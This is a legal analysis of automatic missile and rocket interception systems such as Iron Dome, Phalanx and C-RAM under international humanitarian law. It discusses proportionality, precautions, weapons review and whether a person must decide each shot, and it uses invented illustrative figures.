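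Civilian harm should also count when the victims are the defender's own citizens, as they usually are. Article 50 defines the civilian population as all persons who are civilians. Jeffrey Lovitky, a former US Army lawyer, relies on this definition in the Lieber Institute's *Civilian Protection as an Element of Military Advantage in Determining Proportionality* (2024), citing the ICRC commentary's view that a person's inoffensive character matters more than their nationality. By the same reasoning, if an interceptor hits a rocket early, over the other side's villages, the defender cannot discount deaths there merely because they are on enemy territory.

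The harder problem is assessing the military advantage. When a missile is heading for a warship, destroying it brings a clear military advantage because it saves the ship and its crew. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, an ICRC report on a 2016 meeting of about 20 experts in Quebec, records general agreement that troops defending themselves under fire can count their own survival as a military advantage. Destroying a tank that is about to shoot at them therefore brings a greater advantage than destroying the same tank at rest. But a rocket heading for a block of flats threatens no soldiers, so it is less clear whether saving the residents counts as a military advantage.

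The Quebec experts disagreed about whether protecting civilians can count as a military advantage. Several thought it can, because protecting civilians may be the whole purpose of a military operation, and the UN Security Council sometimes gives forces that mandate. They also thought it ethically strange to accept incidental civilian deaths to kill enemy fighters but not to save many more civilians. A few others doubted that the word "military" could be read so broadly. They worried about what weighing civilian deaths against civilian lives saved could justify, and found it inconceivable that anyone could accept 3,000 or 4,000 incidental deaths to stop a plot on the scale of 11 September 2001. One expert suggested that using force to protect civilians from violence is closer to law enforcement than to military action.

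Lovitky agrees with the first group and adds that the treaty measures the incidental harm an attack causes, so nobody can subtract the harm it prevents. Prevented harm must therefore count as military advantage or be left out of the analysis. The American military's law of war manual says that commanders may consider civilians who would be at risk without the attack, but doesn't specify whether to do so when assessing incidental harm or military advantage.

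Excluding saved civilian lives from military advantage looks least plausible in the case of interception. A rocket in flight will be spent within seconds whatever the defender does, so shooting it down doesn't reduce the enemy's remaining arsenal. If saving the residents doesn't count, there is almost no advantage to weigh against even a small risk from debris, and the law would require the battery to let the rocket hit the flats. The exclusion would also undermine distinction, because destroying the rocket might then offer no "definite military advantage", as the second half of the Article 52 test requires. It is hard to believe that the drafters intended these results.

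One can count the residents here without accepting Lovitky's wider claim about Israeli attacks in Gaza and on the Lebanese border. In those attacks, the harm prevented is what fighters might do later, whereas a rocket is seconds from doing harm and the computer has already estimated where it will land.

### A worked example

Suppose a battery stands beside a town. In this invented example, nine in ten interception attempts succeed, and debris kills an average of one civilian for every twenty attempts, whether or not they succeed. Three rockets are heading for different places.

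| Invented figures | Rocket heading for homes | Rocket heading for farmland | Rocket heading for a military airfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths if it lands | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Expected civilian deaths prevented by firing | 1.35 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Expected civilian deaths from debris | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Military asset at risk | None | None | A parked fighter aircraft |

For the first rocket, firing prevents 27 times as many expected deaths as it causes. The interception is clearly lawful if protecting the residents counts in its favor. Otherwise, there is almost nothing to weigh against the 0.05 deaths it is expected to cause.

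The defender should not fire at the second rocket, because debris would do more than five times as much harm as the interception would prevent. With these figures, interception breaks even when the rocket would cause about 0.056 deaths on landing (0.05 divided by 0.9). Below that, the defender needs some other advantage to justify firing.

Shooting down the third rocket offers a military advantage because it would protect a fighter aircraft. The legal test is whether the harm is excessive relative to that advantage, not whether firing saves lives on balance. Most commanders would think saving the aircraft is worth a one-in-twenty chance of a death, and a court would probably agree.

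It also matters whether the defender assesses each interception separately. According to Lovitky, it is widely accepted that military advantage may come from an attack considered as a whole. Suppose 100 rockets head for homes and 100 for farmland, and the battery fires at all of them. This prevents about 136 expected deaths and causes 10, but 5 of the deaths it causes come from intercepting the farmland rockets, which prevents only 0.9. A favourable total can therefore include a hundred interceptions that the defender should not have made, so a defender whose battery can tell the two groups apart ought to treat them differently.

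Iron Dome can leave a rocket unintercepted by design. Block cites a count by the Israeli analyst Yiftah Shapir that it did so with 875 of 1,506 rockets in the November 2012 fighting. Saving money is an obvious reason, since an interceptor costs around $50,000 and some rockets need two. Block ties the feature to the requirement that self-defence be necessary. It fits at least as well under the IHL rules on proportionality and precautions, because holding fire avoids dropping interceptor debris on people.

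### Precautions for the crew that fires

Article 57(2)(a) requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm, and to refrain from an attack likely to cause excessive harm. For automatic weapons, it is disputed who has to make these judgements and how a crew can meet the related duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

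The second duty has the most practical effect here because it bears on where a battery points, what ammunition it uses and the height at which it tries to intercept a rocket. mPrest, which makes Iron Dome's control software, says in marketing material that the system detonates the target warhead over a neutral area. If that is accurate, it is an example of a precaution built into the system. Article 57(2)(c) also calls for effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Ten seconds before an interception is too late to telephone residents, but a siren that sends them indoors protects them from both the rocket and the debris.

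In treaties on mines and incendiary weapons, states have defined "feasible" as what is practically possible in all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The qualification matters in the case of the first rocket. Suppose that waiting two more seconds would bring the debris down on fields, cutting the expected deaths from debris to 0.01, but would also cut the chance of success from 90 to 85 percent. Total expected deaths would rise from 0.20 to 0.235, because the rocket would get through more often.

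Read literally, the duty to minimise incidental harm favours waiting to fire. A sensible commander would fire at once, and the reference to humanitarian considerations allows for that. But software minimises whatever quantity its designers specified, so a person has to choose between "least debris" and "fewest deaths" well before the rocket appears.

### Siting a battery near civilians

Article 58 sets out what a party must do to protect civilians under its own control. "To the maximum extent feasible", the party must try to move them away from military objectives, avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions against the dangers of military operations.

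For a battery that protects a town, these duties conflict. If the launcher is a military objective, the enemy may attack it, so Article 58(b) favours moving it away. But a short-range system has to be fairly near the people it protects, and protecting them is the kind of precaution Article 58(c) covers. People who live beside a battery may notice the risk of attack more than the protection. In 2017 residents of Seongju in South Korea clashed with police over the arrival of THAAD, an American ballistic missile defence system.

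The drafting history helps the defender. *Defenses*, a law review article on how protective systems change the conduct of war, quotes the ICRC commentary, which reports that several delegations insisted the provision should not affect a state's freedom to organise its national defence. Block relies on the same passage. This history and the word "feasible" probably allow a state to put a battery near a town when the town's protection requires it. They would not excuse placing the launcher in a school playground when an empty hill two kilometres away would do. Article 51(7) also forbids using the residents to shield the launcher.

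Richemond-Barak and Feinberg would remove the conflict by denying that Iron Dome is a military objective on any of the four grounds in Article 52(2). They say the system serves civilians by nature, purpose and use, even if soldiers operate it and it also protects some military sites. They add that its location rarely contributes to military action, because it stands near towns. They would then classify it as "civil defence", a protected category in Articles 61 to 67 that covers tasks such as rescue, firefighting and running shelters. The list of tasks ends with an open-ended item for complementary activities, where they would include missile defence.

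Their motive is humane. If the enemy may lawfully attack the battery, it may also lawfully kill some of the civilians the battery is there to protect. But the treaty text makes the proposed solution very difficult. The open-ended item covers only activities needed to carry out the other listed tasks, and shooting down rockets isn't one of them. Article 67 also limits protection for military personnel in civil defence units to those who carry nothing heavier than light individual weapons, and a launcher holding up to twenty guided missiles far exceeds that limit.

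Another objection is that Iron Dome lets the state using it keep fighting with less harm to its own population, so an enemy would gain a real military advantage by destroying it. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg acknowledge this advantage but think the system's humanitarian purpose should prevail. Their argument is more convincing as a proposal for new law than as a description of current law.

Good defences may also restrict the strikes a state can lawfully make. *Defenses* describes a dispute over whether Iron Dome legally limits Israeli strikes on rocket launchers. Michael Schmitt and John Merriam accept that better defences somewhat reduce the military advantage of such a strike, and therefore the civilian harm it can justify, but they think the effect is small. They argue that destroying launchers has value regardless, that a state shouldn't lose freedom of action because it paid for protection,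 and that stopping 95 percent of the rockets may not remove 95 percent of the terror. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany reply that a system this effective substantially reduces both the need for such strikes and their military advantage. *Defenses* takes the middle position that good defences reduce the advantage of a strike meant to protect civilians immediately, but not of every attack. It also warns that states may invest less in defending their people if the law penalises them for doing it well.

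### Which rules bind states outside the treaty

Several countries that rely heavily on these weapons, including the United States and Israel, are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Customary law, which comes from general state practice and binds states without their signature, still holds them to most of the same rules.

The ICRC's 2005 study is the usual reference on customary law. Gisel notes that it identifies proportionality as a customary rule in both international and non-international armed conflicts, and that it also treats the duty to take feasible precautions against disproportionate attacks as customary. The Guide to Humanitarian Law lists the study's Rules 14 to 24 alongside Articles 57 and 58. These rules include duties to verify targets, choose less harmful means, give warnings and keep military objectives away from densely populated areas. Distinction is also a customary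 rule, and no state seriously disputes it.

Some of the Protocol's rules have weaker support as custom. The study describes the duty to avoid siting military objectives near populated areas as only "arguably" customary in non-international conflicts, a category that includes civil wars and, for many lawyers, fighting between a state and an armed group. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg doubt that the duty to review new weapons is custom, because so few states have set up a procedure for it. The ICRC casebook also raises the question of whether custom matches the Protocol for all attacks on land targets, given how many important air powers have not joined it. But for an interception over a town, an American or Israeli crew has much the same core duties as a German one.

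### Self-defence and peacetime

A separate body of law governs when a state may use force against another state. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits such force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Any force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Proportionality here compares the defensive response with the threat, whereas the IHL rule compares civilian harm with military advantage in a single attack.

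Interception raises few problems under the UN Charter. A state that destroys a missile above its own city uses no force on another state's territory, so it arguably needs no special justification. Block, drawing on the legal scholar Francis Grimal, thinks that launching an interceptor does fall under the Charter's prohibition on force and so must be justified as self-defense under Article 51. Even on that view, a rocket heading for a populated area readily counts as the armed attack that Article 51 requires. Intercepting over a neutral state is legally riskier because belligerents may not send missiles through neutral airspace. Block therefore counts Iron Dome's short range as a legal advantage.

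Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, finds no legal ground for ruling out in advance the use of autonomous weapons in self-defence. She argues that legality depends mostly on how people programmed the weapon and whether they activated it in suitable circumstances. She accepts that a system may still breach the requirements of necessity or proportionality, because designers cannot foresee every condition. She opposes using such weapons for anticipatory strikes, where the law is vague and the machine's behaviour may be unpredictable. That objection rarely applies to a gun that fires only at munitions already in the air.

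The philosopher Frances Kamm has argued that Iron Dome also affects the wider case for war. If it stops most rockets, an offensive in Gaza can save only the few Israelis whom the remaining rockets would have killed, and saving them has to justify the Palestinian civilian deaths. *Defenses* does not fully endorse this argument, but concludes that effective defences somewhat affect how much force a state may use in response.

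IHL applies only when there is an armed conflict. The threshold for a conflict between states is low, and Block cites expert commentary that a single cross-border rocket attack can be enough. Incursions are harder to classify. In September 2025 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and later that month Russian MiG-31 fighters crossed into Estonia's. According to EPC's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law*, an analysis from a Brussels think tank, Poland was entitled to destroy the drones in self-defence because it could not know before impact whether they were armed. In the same analysis, the crewed jets violated Estonian sovereignty, but their overflight was not in itself an armed attack, and NATO's air patrols would not automatically have had the right to shoot them down.

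Human rights law also matters more in peacetime. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may use lethal force to defend people only when it is absolutely necessary, a much stricter test than whether civilian harm is "excessive". In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board. Shooting down an unmanned drone endangers no passengers, but people on the ground have the same right to life. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* notes that the duty to protect life extends to foreseeable threats, which can include debris. A state that left a counter-drone gun in automatic mode beside a working airport in peacetime would find it very hard to show that this was absolutely necessary.

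## Whether the law requires a person to decide each interception

The IHL rules on verifying targets and limiting civilian harm apply to the people who plan or decide on an attack. When a gun in automatic mode shoots at a missile, nobody has decided on that shot. Either the law allows people to make the required decisions earlier and in more general terms, or a navy that uses the automatic mode is breaking the law.

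The case that supervised autonomy is lawful has four premises:

1. IHL restricts what weapons hit and what harm they do, and no rule says that a person must choose each target.
2. People can make the necessary legal judgements when they set the weapon's limits and switch it on.
3. Lawyers check the weapon before anyone uses it, in the review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires.
4. States have used such weapons for decades, and hardly anyone has called them unlawful.

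Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught at the US Naval War College, defend the first three premises in *Out of the Loop*, a response to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. They were mainly thinking of unsupervised weapons, which they said were still at the design stage. The only substantive difference they saw between those weapons and Aegis, Patriot or Iron Dome was that a person with an override watches the existing systems. If their argument works for an unsupervised weapon, it should work more easily for a supervised one. The fourth premise comes from Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, which criticises both sides of the debate for assuming that autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

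### Rules about effects

Schmitt and Thurnher begin with the rules that make a weapon unlawful however it is used. Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It concerns the injury, so it makes no difference whether a sailor or a computer fired. Article 51(4) rules out weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective and weapons whose effects cannot be contained, such as a contagious disease. A gun that tracks one missile and shoots at it passes these tests.

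A weapon can be lawful in itself and still be unlawful to use in a particular place. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. It was too inaccurate to use lawfully against targets in cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, they say, even a machine that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may lawfully be used where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas far from any shipping route.

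Crootof adds that no treaty requires a person to make "a considered and informed decision" before someone is killed. She also thinks the Phalanx avoids a difficulty that anti-personnel weapons face in recognising wounded soldiers whom the law protects. She writes that the Phalanx fires only at missiles and incoming planes, and that it is fair to presume fit combatants are flying the planes. That presumption is the weakest part of her argument, because a gun that checks only speed and heading cannot distinguish a military plane from an airliner flown by civilians.

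Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that the law already implies a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has determined, in every case, that the force is legitimate. Asaro is a philosopher of technology who co-founded a group that campaigns for robot arms control. He derives the duty from the human rights to life and due process, and from the limited conditions under which anyone may override them. He also finds a requirement for human judgement implicit in IHL's principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. He says distinction takes more than sorting people into categories, and cites the ICRC's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking part in hostilities. A soldier has to judge how much harm an act is likely to do, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether it is designed to help one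 side against the other. This can require an understanding of people's intentions and their social situation. He considers proportionality harder still, because there is no fixed way to weigh lives against military objectives.

Asaro argues from due process that a defendant has a right to have a person consider whether a rule fits the case, so a program could not replace the judge even if it reached better verdicts. He applies similar reasoning to armies. A commander can delegate authority to a subordinate because the subordinate is also a responsible person, but the commander must still oversee what the subordinate does. A machine cannot be responsible, so a commander cannot delegate this authority to it. This part of the argument does not depend on Asaro's doubts about what computers can do, some of which are now outdated. In his view, even a machine that made fewer mistakes than a soldier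 should only advise the soldier.

Other opponents combine law and morality. Human Rights Watch warned in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that fully autonomous weapons would lack human qualities that provide legal and other checks on the killing of civilians. It has also objected that such machines would kill without being able to understand the value of a life. O'Connell argues in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that the relevant legal principles derive from moral ones, and that states cannot reinterpret them to stay ahead in an arms race.

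Crootof replies that Asaro has stated a moral principle, or at best proposed a new legal one. Schmitt and Thurnher answer the point about human qualities by noting that emotion has also driven people to atrocities, and that the law expects reasonable conduct rather than perfection. Crootof is probably right about the text. The articles place duties on people, but they don't say that someone must perform those duties again for each shot. A court could infer such a requirement, as courts often do, but the inference would need more support than a broad appeal to human rights and the observation that legal judgement is difficult.

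Asaro's argument also applies poorly to missiles. His principle is about decisions to take human lives, and a missile has nobody on board. It has no intentions to interpret, and it can't be a civilian taking part in hostilities. The remaining difficulties are the danger from debris and the chance that the object is an aircraft. Asaro lists anti-ballistic missile defences and supervisory systems among the "borderline cases" that a treaty could cover or exempt. A Phalanx firing at a small boat is not borderline in the same way, because there are people in the boat.

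### Deciding in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that proportionality and precautions call for subjective judgements, and they thought machines would be unable to make them for the foreseeable future. They argue that people still make these judgements, but earlier. Someone programming the weapon might decide how much civilian harm would be acceptable for destroying a tank and enter a limit above which the weapon holds fire. A commander makes a further judgement when deciding to use the weapon in a particular place, and has to understand both what it can physically do and what values people have built into its software. If the limits are wrong for the place and nobody can change them, the commander must not use it.

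The judgement programmed into a rocket-defence battery might be to ignore rockets that will land in empty fields. An officer then decides whether that setting suits the town that night, which it might not if families are camping in the fields. When a rocket appears, the computer only compares the predicted landing point with a map and doesn't have to weigh the value of what is there.

This method suits missile defence better than hunting tanks. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that destroying a tank brings more military advantage when it is firing on friendly troops than when it is far from the front, so a value for that advantage entered in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. The advantage of stopping a missile that is about to hit a ship hardly changes during the day. The possible harm to civilians changes much more, since it depends on who is flying nearby and who is underneath.

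Advance judgements also get less reliable with time. Schmitt and Thurnher say that the more time has passed since a person last programmed the weapon, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable the decision to use it becomes. Crootof thinks a commander can approve a range of possible engagements in one area over a limited period, but not for long missions or unknown territory, where too much is unpredictable. Her example of a long mission is a proposed robot that would forage for plants to fuel itself. At the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting, one speaker suggested that a weapon would be "unlawfully autonomous" if nobody could reasonably predict that it would comply with IHL.

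A close-in gun has a range of about a mile and can't move on its own, so the area it covers is easy to limit. The limit on time is less clear, because a crew can leave the gun in automatic mode for a minute or for a whole watch.

### How long one attack can last

Richard Moyes, of the British organisation Article 36, spoke at the same meeting. In the summary the ICRC published, he argues that the word "attack" limits how far ahead people can decide. In his view, IHL requires people to make certain judgements about each attack, because only people can apply the law. The advantage from destroying an object also depends on the circumstances at the time. He concludes that a machine cannot go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement and some way to act on it.

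Moyes accepts that one attack may involve many shots at many objects. But he says it needs some boundary in space, time or concept, or a government could call a whole campaign one attack and have a general approve it once. He worries that autonomous weapons will encourage governments to stretch the term in this way. Civilians would then lose protection even if the wording of the law stayed the same, because someone judging an attack over the next ten minutes in one valley can take account of risks that they could not if judging the next month in a province.

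Suppose a warship enters a strait and the captain puts the gun in automatic mode for six hours. Two missiles arrive in the first hour and three more in the fifth. If switching on the gun began a single attack, the captain's judgement at the start covers all five missiles. If the ship's response to each group of missiles was a separate attack, Moyes would want another judgement before the second. If no missile had come, it would be strange to say the ship had been attacking for six hours.

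The last point suggests that the attack begins when the gun fires, and that the captain decided on it beforehand, on the condition that a missile came. People often make conditional decisions like this. An officer may order sentries to shoot at anyone who storms the gate, and nobody thinks the officer has to approve the order again when someone does. But sentries can notice that the people running towards the gate are refugees, while a gun can respond only to what its sensors and rules cover. Anti-personnel mines are the worst example of a conditional decision that stays in effect after the reasons for it are gone, and many states have banned them by treaty.

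So it may be more useful to ask how long the facts behind the captain's decision stay true than to count attacks. A missile heading for the ship is still a military objective in the fifth hour, but by then an airliner may have changed course or a rescue helicopter may have taken off. The captain's judgement can be no more up to date than the ship's information about these other aircraft. Constantly updated flight paths, like those C-RAM's computer receives, partly solve this problem.

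A supervising officer who keeps checking the air traffic and leaves the gun on is, in effect, renewing the captain's decision every few minutes. Doing nothing can be a judgement if the officer has the information to reach a different conclusion and the authority to act on it, though Moyes might object that it is not. An officer who is busy with something else has not renewed the decision, so the legal assessment has to rest on what the captain knew when the ship entered the strait.

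Under this reading, six hours is defensible in an empty ocean but hard to defend under a busy air route. The reading also leaves much to the commander's judgment, which worried Moyes. The firmer boundary he proposes would prevent more abuse, but he acknowledges that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit, and he wants states to agree on one.

### When a crew has to use the slower mode

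Schmitt and Thurnher's account of precautions restricts automatic fire more than their general conclusion suggests. An attacker has to choose the means that will harm civilians least, provided this does not sacrifice military advantage. They infer from this that an autonomous weapon is forbidden when a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting the operator at significant risk.

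The rule covers means and methods, so it should also apply to a choice between two modes of the same weapon. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crew can stop a single slow missile 95 percent of the time whether it approves the shot or lets the weapon fire automatically, but that automatic fire is three times as likely to hit a civilian aircraft by mistake. A crew with good reason to believe something like this would have to approve the shot itself. If six missiles arrived together and approving each shot would let two of them through, the crew could lawfully use automatic mode, provided that the expected civilian harm was not excessive.

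IHL can therefore require a person to decide on a particular interception, even though it has no general rule requiring this. The requirement is most likely to apply to slow drones, which often leave time to look at an image. IHL could also require the crew to let the machine fire instead, if automatic fire were less likely to hit civilians and nothing else differed. Schmitt and Thurnher think this could happen, and they object to a ban partly because it would remove the safer option.

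A captain needs to know how often mistakes occur in each mode under conditions like the present ones, but such mistakes are too rare for combat records to give a reliable rate. Most crews will have to rely on tests and their navy's instructions.

### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57(2)(b) provides the best textual argument for keeping a person involved after the weapon is switched on. Under it, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that" the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Moyes cites this provision in arguing that people must be able to act on their legal judgements in time.

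Article 57(2)(a) gives some support to the argument that a person must decide, because it puts its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but sub-paragraph (b) does not say who must cancel an attack. A defender of automatic weapons could therefore argue that a machine complies if it stops firing when a target fails one of its checks. Schmitt and Thurnher call such programmed limits "shut-down criteria", which make the weapon disengage or request guidance from an operator.

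A shut-down rule can only deal with problems that its designers foresaw. Suppose a controller radios that an airliner has lost its transponder and is descending towards the ship. This is now apparent to people on the bridge, but the gun's system does not have the information. Someone has to be able to stop the gun or make it ignore that aircraft, or the ship cannot do what the article requires. So the duty seems to presuppose a person with some control, at least when people may learn something that the machine cannot detect.

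Automatic interception differs from artillery fire, which no one says violates Article 57(2)(b) even though a crew cannot recall a shell. The duty to cancel must apply only while cancelling is still possible, but an artillery crew knows what it is shooting at before it fires. In automatic mode, nobody has identified the object before the radar finds it, so the time between detection and firing is the only chance for a person to discover a mistake about that object. Firing without a person's decision removes this safeguard, which the artillery crew has already used.

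A navy also could not avoid the duty by leaving the console empty so that nothing became apparent to anyone, because it must take constant care and do everything feasible to verify targets. If a crew can spare someone to watch, and watching would make a difference, the law probably requires it. This is a stronger legal reason for supervision than any supposed rule that a person must choose the targets.

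How much the supervisor can do depends on the time available. If a slow missile is seen early, the supervisor has a minute or so before the gun fires, which is enough to act on a radio call. When there are only a few seconds, or none, the duty to cancel adds almost nothing, and the people responsible have to prevent mistakes beforehand by restricting where the system is switched on and what it can hit.

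Suspending an interception also carries a risk that suspending an ordinary attack usually does not. A bridge will normally still be there tomorrow if a pilot breaks off from bombing it, but a missile keeps coming while a ship's crew suspends fire to check a track. The law accounts for this through the concept of feasibility, so a supervisor does not have to stop the gun over a slight doubt. But the reason for stopping can be very strong when the object may be an airliner with hundreds of people on board.

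### What a weapons review can check

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". They must start this review early in a weapon's development. Schmitt and Thurnher believe that states outside the Protocol must also review new weapons before using them, although some lawyers dispute this. Schmitt and Thurnher find less agreement that these states must review new tactics, which count as methods of warfare.

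Under the US Air Force's guidance, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, lawyers reviewing a weapon first check whether a specific rule bans it. They then check whether it would cause superfluous injury and whether operators can direct it at a specific military objective. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal, intended use and do not have to foresee every misuse. They generally leave out proportionality and precautions, because these depend on the circumstances of each attack.

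A Phalanx could therefore pass its review without anyone establishing that a tired supervisor can recognise an airliner in 20 seconds. A state is free to test this, and the American directive requires realistic tests for other reasons. But passing an Article 36 review shows only that a weapon has some lawful use. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that reviews look at the weapon "as such", and doubt that they will stop states from developing autonomous weapons as a class.

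Software also complicates legal review because it keeps changing afterward. Schmitt and Thurnher think any significant modification needs a new review, and the Air Force's policy covers planned modifications to existing weapons. Asaro says that giving an approved weapon autonomous targeting or firing creates a new means or method that needs review. On that view, a software update that added an automatic mode to an older missile battery would require another review, even if the launcher and missiles stayed the same.

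What counts as a significant change is less clear for a system that is already automatic. Replacing the gun's barrel probably would not affect which objects it fires at. Lowering its minimum target speed to engage drones could expose light aircraft to attack, yet a crew can make that change at a console during a deployment. A sensible reviewer would approve a range of settings and state the conditions in which each is safe. The reviewer also needs to know which updates will follow and who will test them.

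A system that learned from experience would be harder to review, because its behaviour could change without anyone deciding to modify it. Participants at the ICRC meeting discussed letting a weapon adapt in some functions while strictly limiting others. For example, a defence system might learn to filter radar clutter but be unable to change its list of permitted targets. This helps only if the two functions are independent. If the filter learns to discard the wrong echoes, the system will apply its targeting rules to bad data.

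Regular reviews are a partial solution. Brian Hall told the ICRC meeting that lawyers periodically review C-RAM to ensure that its use is lawful, which is better than relying on approval given in the year of purchase. Frequent reviews would not meet Moyes's more basic objection. If autonomous weapons lead governments to accept ever broader interpretations of what counts as one attack, reviewers will apply those interpretations too, and the weapons will pass more easily because their own use has loosened the standard.

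### Decades of use

Crootof defines an autonomous weapon by its capability to select and engage targets independently, and the Phalanx and Aegis fit the definition. In its "casualty" mode, meant for when the operators are incapacitated, Aegis can use defensive force by itself. She argues that because states have deployed such systems with "little to no critique", autonomous weapons as a class cannot be inherently unlawful. She notes that several countries kept using Aegis even though it may have contributed to the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, and that not even the strongest critics of autonomous weapons have called this use unlawful in itself.

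This argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that existing counter-munition systems are lawful. Long use supports this, especially because many of the states involved have military lawyers and are parties to Additional Protocol I. The Netherlands is a party, and its Goalkeeper gun can engage a target by itself. If a treaty's parties agree in practice on its meaning, lawyers can use that practice to interpret it. The spread of these guns suggests that many governments do not read Article 57 as requiring a person to decide on every shot.

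The evidence is weaker than the number of guns suggests, because a state can own a gun with an automatic mode without using that mode. In a footnote, Crootof herself cites the close-in gun as an autonomous weapon that crews operate only in semi-autonomous modes. Boulanin and Verbruggen, however, assumed that such guns normally run with a human on the loop. If Crootof is right about the mode, her best example shows that states accept guns capable of firing on their own, but it is little evidence that they accept using them that way.

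Her treatment of Iron Dome and C-RAM is similarly ambiguous. She first says they would be semi-autonomous if the operator has to give the command to fire, then lists them as autonomous in her chart, apparently because she thinks approval within a few seconds can be a "rubber stamp". She would treat a system as effectively autonomous unless the operator has enough time to assess the target, its military significance and the likely harm to others. This is a reasonable way to classify weapons, but it is poor evidence of what states have accepted, because a government that insists on an operator's approval may believe that the approval matters.

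The second claim, that customary law now permits supervised autonomy, is harder to establish. Custom requires a general practice that states accept as law. Lawyers usually count silence as acceptance only if other states were in a position to object and the situation called for an objection. Neither condition clearly holds here. Most states do not know which mode a foreign warship is using. And when a gun destroys a missile over the sea, only the government that launched the missile has a grievance, and it is unlikely to object that the gun fired automatically.

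But supporters of these systems may not need such a custom, because states are free to intercept munitions automatically if no rule prohibits it. Custom would matter if a court accepted Asaro's implied duty and then had to decide whether state practice had created an exception. Crootof makes the more limited point that whatever evidence of custom exists goes against Asaro, which seems correct for missiles.

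The third claim, that the precedent extends to other weapons, does not follow from the first two. One lawful autonomous weapon disproves the statement that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, but it does not show whether any other autonomous weapon is lawful. A drone that searches a town for fighters, for example, raises questions about whether people are surrendering, wounded or civilians. These questions do not arise for a missile-defence gun.

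Crootof mostly respects this limit. In 2015 she thought that autonomous weapons could not lawfully be used on long missions or in unknown environments, and she called for new international rules. Her argument also works best against a critic who condemns every weapon that meets her definition. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, Human Rights Watch had not proposed banning human-supervised systems. A campaigner who wants to ban only weapons outside human supervision can consistently accept that the Phalanx is lawful.

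### Norms that nobody wrote down

Practice can influence what governments find acceptable without creating law. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, distinguishes legal norms from social norms, which are shared and often unspoken ideas about appropriate behaviour. States have repeatedly endorsed human control or oversight in official texts, including the guiding principles that the GGE adopted in 2019. These texts do not specify how much control is enough, and Bode argues that military practice has been determining this since the 1960s.

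Bode discusses air defence first because it is among the oldest and most widespread uses of automated targeting. Designers wanted faster reactions, so they gave more tasks to the machine. In the French Crotale system, for example, detection and tracking decisions are automatic, and the operator has a limited time to override the sensor that the software has selected. Operators now have a smaller but more complicated role, a problem Bode had already studied with Watts. Bode concludes that by continuing to buy and use such systems, states appear to have accepted a reduced human role in specific decisions to use force, without having to announce or vote for a lower standard.

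She sees related developments in loitering munitions, which are uncrewed aircraft that circle over an area and dive on a target. At least 15 militaries have them. Manufacturers usually say that a person is in or on the loop, but many hint that the weapon could attack by itself. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 as having autonomous and manual modes. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the weapon autonomously, STM said that an operator fully performs its missions. Buyers who get used to a few seconds of supervision over a missile-defence gun may be less troubled by similar supervision over a munition that searches for vehicles to attack.

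This is a plausible account of how expectations change, and it explains why lawfulness today should not end the discussion. It is harder to show that air defence caused the later changes, because the same pressures could have produced both. Engineers may automate a loitering munition because the enemy jams its radio link, without considering the Phalanx. Evidence that governments or manufacturers cited missile-defence guns to justify weapons for other targets would strengthen the causal claim. Bode also relies on open sources, which show what the systems can do more clearly than how crews use them.

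Even if Bode is right about the social norm, silence about missile-defence guns does not imply acceptance of the same low level of control over weapons used against other targets. People may have had good reasons to accept very little control over these guns, since the target has no civilian use, the danger is immediate, and the gun covers a small area. A government can consistently accept automatic fire for those reasons and reject it where they are absent. Bode warns that the low level of control may persist after people stop discussing the reasons for it. Governments can reduce this risk by saying why they accept these guns when they write their rules.

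### The Martens Clause

The last legal argument for a human decision rests on the Martens Clause rather than a specific rule. The clause first appeared in a Hague treaty of 1899 and is now in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I. In cases that treaties do not cover, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The International Court of Justice has treated the clause as customary law and called it an effective way of addressing rapid changes in military technology.

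Lawyers disagree about how far the Martens Clause restricts weapons. On a broad reading, a weapon that offends humanity or the public conscience is unlawful for that reason alone. Human Rights Watch wants reviewers to apply the clause to new weapons, and Schmitt and Thurnher note that the ICRC has taken the same position. Schmitt and Thurnher prefer a narrow reading, on which the clause applies only where other law leaves a gap. They argue that treaties and custom now regulate weapons so thoroughly that the clause is very unlikely to make an otherwise lawful weapon unlawful.

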